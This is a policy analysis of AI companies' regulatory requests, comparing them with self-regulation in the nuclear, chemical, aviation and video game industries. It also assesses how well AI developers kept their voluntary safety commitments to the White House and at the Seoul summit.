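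These theories allow two nearly opposite accusations. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts rules so heavy that only rich companies can afford to follow them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, worry about rules so weak that companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

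The bill Anthropic drafted in October fits the second accusation better. Its outside evaluators would have certified themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A small developer could probably afford such an audit, so the requirement would do little to keep competitors out, but it would give large developers a good way to buy approval.

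### What a $20 million rule would cost

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, audits and lawyers, whatever its size. The figures are invented.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost if developers under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $40 million | 50% | 0% |

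Without an exemption, the law could easily put the smallest developer out of business while barely affecting the largest. The exemption protects the smallest developer but doesn't help the one with $600 million in revenue, which still pays about 83 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest developer does. If the mid-sized company makes a 10 percent profit, or $60 million, the law costs it a third of that.

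The exemption also gives a company a reason to stop growing. Compliance costs it nothing at $499 million in revenue but $20 million at $501 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit, it has to add another $100 million in revenue to recover that cost. Its owners might sell to one of the giants instead. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding duties gradually as a company grows.

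Anthropic's June framework had an exemption like this. The framework covered only developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The start-up with $40 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, in which case a $20 million compliance bill would add less than 2 percent to that spending. So Sacks's worry about start-ups applies much better to a law without such thresholds than to the one Anthropic proposed.

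The cost could be much higher than $20 million, though. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4 percent of revenue for the $50 billion company and 33 percent for the $600 million one. Smaller developers would presumably need fewer evaluators, but a law that copied Anthropic's arrangement without adjusting for size would be a serious barrier to them.

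In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that compliance costs protect established companies because smaller ones lack the money and lawyers to cope. Investors had made the same point at a Justice Department workshop in May 2024, where David George of Andreessen Horowitz said that new agencies and compliance requirements favor "Big Tech over Little [Tech]" (Department of Justice, *Promoting Competition in AI*).

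They are probably right about AI companies in general, but less so about those that build frontier models. Chilson himself observed that leading companies spend billions on research and that 11 developers had models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. A newcomer that can raise billions of dollars for chips is unlikely to give up over a $20 million legal bill.

Developers of open models might be unable to comply with some rules, however much they spend. If a law requires a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that lets anyone download its model can't comply, because it can't delete other people's copies. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The requirement could still be justified if the model were dangerous enough, but it would benefit the companies that keep their models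 closed.

### Why a sincere company might ask for both

A company that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast can want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. People outside Anthropic share this view. More than 1,100 people signed the July statement on competitive pressure, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The AI Daily Brief. John Schulman of Thinking Machines also signed, although his company is much younger and might be expected to suffer under a cartel of established companies.

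Anthropic has used similar reasoning to justify its existence. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies focused on safety should be among those building it. But this argument can excuse almost anything profitable. If Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to do good, then a bigger model, a faster release and a larger share sale can all count as safety work. The argument is more believable when the company can say in advance what would make it stop.

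A rule also isn't bad just because a company that supports it stands to gain. In 1986, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals known as CFCs, came out in favor of international limits on them. It had been working on substitutes, which limits on CFCs would help it sell. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty that governments signed the next year helped stop the damage.

If self-interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit many of the critics' arguments too. Cohere competes with Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and in start-ups that rules might burden. Gomez and George could still be right, but their interests are a reason to check their claims, as Amodei's interests are for his.

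A request for relief can support a request for rules. Antitrust law may stop competitors from slowing down together, so a company that wants a slowdown has a reason to ask for an exemption. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with a June essay by Anthropic's research institute that raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Anthropic had therefore been thinking about a joint slowdown for months before it asked for a waiver. But this defense doesn't work for every kind of relief. The threat of a negligence lawsuit, unlike antitrust law, usually encourages a company to be careful.

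### Five tests

Outsiders can't read an executive's mind, but they can look at what a company is willing to give up. Five questions help:

1. Would the rule cost the company that is asking for it?
2. Does the company support a bill once somebody has written it?
3. Does it follow the rule before it has to?
4. Is the relief no wider than the safety aim requires?
5. Could a new competitor still enter the market?

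The questions about cost and early compliance can conflict. If Anthropic already uses embedded evaluators, a law requiring them costs it almost nothing, which is Karpf's complaint. But if it didn't use them, critics would call it a hypocrite. Early compliance is therefore most convincing when it was expensive and the company had no guarantee that its rivals would have to do the same.

| Request | Would it cost the company? | Support for written bills | Early compliance | Is the relief narrow enough? | Room for newcomers |
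|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's national rules, September 2026 | Yes, though perhaps not much | Mixed | Some | It said talks on safety needed no waiver | Good, if only the most powerful models are covered |
| Anthropic's antitrust waiver | Less than slowing down alone | No bill to judge it by | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes for safety talks, no for a broad exemption | Doubtful |
| Overriding state laws | No, it saves money | Strong for the companies' own drafts | Some | Only if federal duties are as strong | Good, since small companies save too |
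| Limits on liability | No, it saves money | OpenAI yes, Anthropic no | Yes, which makes the protection cheap | No | Poor under the Illinois bill |

#### OpenAI's national rules

OpenAI asked for rules that would apply to itself and a few close rivals, so it is hard to accuse it of trying to crush small start-ups. Chris Lehane also saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety, so the request doesn't combine new rules with antitrust relief, as the proposals that alarmed Ferguson did.

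OpenAI's record on actual bills is less encouraging. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although by September 2026 it was supporting state bills that it had not endorsed before. On 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, it published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology found much more detail in the blueprint about overriding state laws than about measuring risk. OpenAI could resolve some of the doubt by endorsing a federal bill that gives an agency real power over its models. Its November memo, by contrast, gave governments no specific role.

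#### Anthropic's waiver

It is hard to say how much Anthropic would give up in a joint slowdown. Amodei's assurance that developers would keep their commercial advantage gives other companies a good reason to join, but it also means Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice much. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and the leading company has the most to gain if all of them keep their positions.

The effect on Anthropic would depend on how the rule is designed. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait 90 days before helping build their successors, the rival might cut the lead to about one month. If every developer has to wait after each new generation of models, the lead would stay at four months. A leading company that supported the first version would be giving up a valuable part of its lead.

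Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. It has postponed its next training run and moved dozens of technical employees to work on safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others due to join them, InfoCom reports. These people could otherwise have been improving products. Outsiders can't tell how far the delay set Anthropic back, since only Anthropic knows what its schedule would have been, but the delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

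The waiver's scope is harder to defend. A narrow waiver for safety conversations is roughly what the aim requires, and even that may be more than it needs, since *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to remove the legal fear. The broad exemption companies were seeking by October goes well beyond conversations, and it would also subject newcomers to an industry pace they had no part in choosing.

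#### Overriding state laws

In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as quoted by The Straits Times. The principle is sensible, and the company's draft bill in October was a chance to apply it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a good case that the company's draft bill fell short of its stated commitment to safety. Besides overriding state rules on frontier AI, the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In return, the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to block a model. The judge would have had to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that blocking would do to the model's developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed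 out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The department also could never have set standards for evaluators, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

Hashim liked some parts of the draft, including its security requirements, which he thought better than those in the FRONTIER Act. But the relief was much wider than a company would need if its only problem were conflicting state paperwork. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an Anthropic official conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to rewrite it. Imprecise wording could explain why the draft affected more state powers than intended, but not why the federal powers were so weak.

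Anthropic's earlier record with state bills is better, though people disagree about how much better. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says the company "waffled" on SB 1047, but Anthropic ended up supporting the bill more than most of its competitors did. It also endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it, which is the kind of evidence that matters most for its credibility. It has yet to endorse a strong federal bill. Bullock predicts that it will "continue to vigorously oppose strong federal and state safety legislation", whatever its employees say.

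#### Limits on liability

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, does badly on nearly every test. It would have saved the company money if a catastrophe occurred, mainly in exchange for reports, and the largest developers already publish much of this material. The bill's $100 million threshold would have left a developer whose model cost $50 million to train with no protection. That has some logic, since a cheaper model is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the largest companies would still have received a benefit that their smaller rivals did not.

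Catastrophes are hard to insure against. That could justify a cap on damages combined with compulsory insurance or a fund for victims, but it would not justify letting a careless developer pay nothing.

Anthropic looks better in this comparison, since it opposed the bill and Amodei has rejected this kind of protection. Representative Ro Khanna wants to go further and has called for civil liability and criminal penalties when an AI system does something illegal, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). We would learn more about a company's commitment to accountability from its response to a bill like that than from its opposition to a rival's liability shield.

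### Safety, sales and the Nasdaq listing

Commercial motives don't always conflict with safety. Amodei wrote in his November essay that thousands of people have joined Anthropic, many of them because of some responsible practice. When a recruit accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them this. Customers sometimes respond similarly.

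If he is right, a reputation for caution is worth money, and Anthropic would have reason to protect it even if its executives cared only about profit. That incentive would make the company's good behavior more likely to last but less useful as evidence of its motives. It would also favor visible precautions over equally useful ones that recruits and customers never hear about.

Anthropic's share listing sharpens the conflict. Before the listing, Karpf noted that the company was boasting of a potential market worth more than $30 trillion. On 19 November, Amodei visited Nasdaq's New York site for the listing. Eleven days later, he published the essay calling for a slower industry and announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model. The shares were trading about 8 percent higher that day, at around $99, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays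 Claude update* (2026).

A cynic might say that investors expected regulation to protect Anthropic. Investors might also have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter, or the price might have risen for reasons unrelated to the essay, since other AI shares were moving too. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The timing is also ambiguous, because Anthropic announced the delay after it had sold the shares, when the announcement could neither help the sale nor put it at risk.

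The listing's longer-term effects matter more. Public shareholders can compare Anthropic's growth with its rivals' every quarter, and employees whose wealth depends on the share price may become less patient with delays. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law lets its directors weigh its mission against profit, but doesn't force them to choose the mission. A listing does help in one way, by making false safety claims riskier for executives, who can be sued for securities fraud if they mislead investors. But that risk might also encourage a company to promise less.

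Amodei anticipated part of this problem in June 2025, when he opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported his argument that companies might have less reason to be open about their models as the models became more powerful, and that a law might be needed to keep them disclosing. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who now answers to public shareholders. If he expects them to push for speed, he has a good reason to want a law that removes the choice. But the same shareholders have a reason to want Anthropic's lobbyists to weaken that law.

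When the new Congress meets in January, Anthropic will have a chance to support a strong bill that it didn't write. Anthropic's postponed training run is also due to start that month, but Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security.

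## When has self-policing worked in other industries?

Self-policing has worked best in industries where somebody outside could both notice a failure and punish it. American nuclear operators improved a great deal after 1979 under an industry body with a powerful regulator behind it. Chemical companies ran a program without penalties that probably did not reduce pollution, although it may have prevented accidents. Video game publishers rate their own games with little government help, but a wrong rating does little damage. Boeing's employees approved parts of its aircraft on behalf of a regulator that knew too little about those parts, and 346 people died in two crashes.

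### Why companies police themselves

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation, because outsiders can't easily tell the careful ones from the careless ones. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites financial research that found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company recalling them. Electric utilities' shares also fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Careful companies therefore have reason to worry about careless rivals. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

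Customers and insurers may add to the pressure. A manufacturer might buy only from suppliers that follow a safety code, and an insurer might charge a careful plant less. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that while some insurers have enforced safety codes, others have underpriced risks to win business.

Companies also police themselves to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organize for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Companies can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves just enough that the added benefit of a law to consumers would be no greater than the cost of campaigning for it.

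In an invented example, an industry causes 100 units of harm, and a law would cut this to 40. Campaigning for the law would cost the public the equivalent of 20 units. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns, because it can gain 60 units for 20. If the companies cut the harm to 60 themselves, the law would save only another 20, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public bears 60 units either way, since the law would leave 40 units of harm and take 20 to win. But the companies have made a smaller cut than the law would have required and have saved the cost of lobbying. If they cut slightly more than they need to, both sides do better than they would after a political fight.

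The public gains less from self-policing when laws are harder to pass. If the campaign costs 50 units instead of 20, companies need only cut the harm to 90 to prevent it. They therefore gain by making campaigns more expensive, for instance by spending against legislators who write safety bills, as Leading the Future did against Alex Bores. The public also loses if companies can undo their restraint once the campaign has broken up. An AI company can easily do this by rewriting a safety policy, whereas a factory rarely tears out a filter it has paid for.

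Some evidence supports the model. Maxwell and colleagues used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. But people may settle for less than the model predicts. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Some of these people may have reasonably decided that the program had solved enough of the problem, but if modest programs relieve the pressure for stricter rules, companies have little reason to offer more.

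In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, some companies lobby for inefficient rules and then benefit from behaving better than the rules require. The public can end up better or worse off, depending on the costs of political capture.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to adopt the program, which contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress.

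King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had reduced pollution in their 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The trade association that ran the program had not expelled anyone for failing to meet its requirements, and a member of its board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how competitors can punish each other.

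King and Lenox found that companies in the program started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. The researchers used federal records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Only 130 of the companies were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

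The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time. But that test could use only data from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program hadn't helped its members improve than that it had made them worse. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half during the period, and they suggest that the program may have contributed a little by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

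In 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published a study of Responsible Care that used records from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. Companies that join a program may differ from those that don't, so the economists predicted membership partly from facts that shouldn't directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that the program raised pollution at members' plants by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside it. That is a large effect, given that pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year.

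By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the program reduced accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. They estimated that it prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 member plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction.

That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is relative to an estimate of how many accidents the members would have had outside the program. Members' plants actually had more accidents than the others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* When the economists instead matched similar plants, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Adding that to the members' actual rate would imply a fall of about 29 percent, from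 2.25 to 1.59.

One plausible reason the program might have prevented accidents without reducing pollution is that an accident exposes the plant's owner to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, whereas the law didn't restrict several of the toxic chemicals. Managers can also prevent many accidents just by paying more attention, but they often have to buy new equipment to cut pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that chief executives had to sign annual safety reports and that peers pressured laggards at regional meetings. If they are right, the program mainly helped companies do what was already in their interest.

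Responsible Care also protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after the program began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. The companies therefore got much of what they wanted from the program, even though members weren't cutting pollution any faster than non-members. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members also received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) concluded that companies joined a voluntary federal pollution program partly because they expected less scrutiny.

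The industry later tightened the program, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside certification may not have made the plants safer, though. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically significant effect on accidents. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell whether the program caused it.

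### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the most encouraging case among dangerous industries. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that owned American reactors feared that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," its founding chairman said, as quoted by Barnett and King.

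INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities, who can recognize bad practice because they run similar reactors. The team watches operators at work, examines maintenance and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At closed annual meetings, INPO shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, so an executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face peers whose companies it endangers. The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance.

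A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because there was no group of reactors outside INPO to compare with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its own rules after the accident.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits both peer pressure and the regulator, the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's executives could persuade most utilities on their own, but a stubborn one knew that the NRC could close its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

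At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure had more force once the regulator had closed the plant and it was losing money. INPO, the industry's self-policing body, had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

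INPO's system also has weaknesses. It keeps the grades secret, which encourages operators to be frank about mistakes but prevents the public from checking its work. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the damage was growing.

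### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying that new planes are safe. There is a good practical case for this. In 2019 the agency's acting head said it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. American airlines had also gone almost ten years without a major fatal crash, so delegation was at least compatible with a very good safety record.

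Two new Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who did the FAA's work. In September 2020, a House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the test,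 but nobody told the agency. The committee found that the FAA had about 45 people overseeing about 1,500 such employees.

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss had not made its managers careful enough. This should worry anyone who expects fear of a catastrophe to keep AI companies safe without outside pressure.

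### Video game ratings

Self-policing can also work with very little government involvement. In 1993, senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to create a federal ratings commission. The industry responded in 1994 with the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which gives games age ratings. The FTC later sent teenagers into shops to test how well retailers were enforcing the ratings. The share who could buy a game rated for people 17 and over fell from 85 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2012.

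Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo don't allow unrated games on their consoles, and most large retailers won't stock them, so a publisher that defies the ratings board loses most of its market. Breaches are also easy to see. In 2005, players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the rating to adults only, and major retailers took the game off their shelves.

The threat of a law helped start the system but doesn't seem to have been needed to keep it going. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on selling violent games to minors, which made further legislation much less likely. Retailers did just as well in the FTC's next test. This suggests that companies don't always stop policing themselves when the threat of legislation fades.

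The stakes are much lower than in frontier AI. If the board gives a game the wrong rating, some children see content their parents would have kept from them. The board can correct the rating within days, and parents can look at the game themselves. Few people would accept the same margin of error for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

### Which companies keep their promises?

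Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked in 2010 when companies do what they have promised. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves in return for lower penalties.

Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators frequently inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can't replace ordinary enforcement.

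Frequent inspections helped while explicit threats didn't, probably because a company that makes a promise while facing a penalty mainly wants to escape the penalty and loses interest afterwards. Regular inspections affect careful and careless companies alike and continue after the promise.

Short and Toffel found that plants that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. This is encouraging for self-policing, but they also found that regulators then inspected those plants less. The danger is that regulators may reward a promise by cutting the inspections that help companies keep it. A similar problem would arise if AI companies got relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, as OpenAI proposed in 2025.

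### How frontier AI compares

The successful cases have several conditions in common, although no industry had all of them in full.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Boeing | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | A few dozen utilities | About 1,500 companies, most of them outside the program | One company | Many publishers, but few console makers |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
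| Visible breaches | Yes, to visiting experts | Accidents yes, pollution less so | No, the FAA missed the key facts | Yes, to any player |
| Power to exclude | Mainly through insurers and the NRC | Never used | The FAA could withdraw Boeing's authority | Yes, through consoles and shops |
| Regulator in the background | Strong | Moderate | Strong on paper | Weak |
| Outcome | Much safer, for several reasons | No gain on pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | Two fatal crashes | Good compliance |

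Frontier AI has few firms, which makes self-policing easier. Five developers signed the White House Accord, far fewer than the utilities that formed INPO. But AI customers can switch to a foreign model or download one for free, whereas American electricity customers couldn't switch to a Chinese reactor, and nobody could start a rival nuclear utility in a few months.

AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry. But the comparison with nuclear utilities is weaker than it looks, because the utilities mostly had local monopolies and regulated prices. They didn't gain customers when another utility's reactor failed, and they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. An AI company might well gain customers after a rival's accident. If it also expects to win the market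 by moving first, it may accept the damage to the industry's reputation. As Responsible Care shows, an industry can also repair its reputation without doing much about the underlying harm.

Breaches are much harder to see in AI than in most of these industries. INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run reactor looked like, and King and Lenox could measure pollution because federal law required plants to report it. AI has few public records like those pollution reports, and experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. King and Lenox argue that self-policing probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and impose penalties. But an AI company could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside knew it existed. State laws on incident reporting will help, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

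Nobody in AI can control access to a whole market the way a console maker can. Cloud providers and chipmakers come closest, because frontier developers need enormous computing power to train models. Nvidia signed the accord and could in principle refuse to supply a reckless developer. But it would lose sales, some developers design their own chips, and a joint refusal by several suppliers could break antitrust law.

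The largest difference between the nuclear industry and AI is that nuclear self-policing had a regulator behind it. The NRC could close a reactor whether or not its owner had joined INPO, but no American federal agency has a comparable power written specifically for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would create one. Until something like it passes, the main pressure on AI companies to keep their promises is the threat that Congress or the states will act, and Trump's veto makes a strong federal law less likely.

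That power wouldn't be enough if the agency depended on developers to tell it what their models can do. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX and had decades of experience with aircraft, but it relied too much on Boeing for information about the plane. An AI agency would start with less experience and a technology that changes much faster, so it would need its own experts and direct access to the models to avoid the same mistake.

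## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary safety promises, but mainly the ones that required little of them or helped them sell their products. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence that 16 companies had done, on average, about half of what they promised the Biden administration. The most demanding promise was to stop developing a model that the company couldn't make safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

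### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their own models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

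The commitments were loosely worded. Companies committed "generally" to "protecting children", for example, with no explanation of what would count as doing so. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so it would not have applied to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

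The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were stricter in one important way. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them very high.

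Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. They work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests whether a new model has it. If it does, the company has to add stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before developing it further.

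Most of the thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI describes what a model with "High" or "Critical" capability could do, but the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between most of these descriptions and particular test results. Two honest people could therefore disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached a threshold.

Even a precisely worded promise doesn't help much if outsiders can't check it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that much. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could in theory have caught up later. But the public learned about the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked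 to a reporter.

### How well did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from their text. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator. With 16 companies, that required 480 judgments. Two researchers made each judgment independently and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

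OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with four points (13 percent). The average was 53 percent.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Joining the forum may have helped, but its members also include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford large safety teams and attract a lot of scrutiny. The scores also don't show how much the companies would have done without making the promises.

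Companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent. Eight of the 16 companies received full credit simply because they didn't make models that produce audio or images. That credit was worth four points, the same as Apple's total score. The eight companies that did make such models still did well, averaging 84 percent. All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, which helps them advertise those models.

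The companies did much worse on some commitments that matter more for safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk the White House had listed. They were also the only two to show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying its developer and remove its safeguards, so weak security can undo a lot of other safety work. Eleven companies scored zero. The average was 17 percent according to the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its detailed results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The averages differ because Palantir gets full marks in the detailed results, but the introduction lists it among the companies with zero.

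A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and left out press reports and leaks. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and describing a defense in detail can help an attacker. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

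The method could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave points for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. The 53 percent average therefore measures how much the companies have shown in public, and the share of promises they actually kept could be higher or lower.

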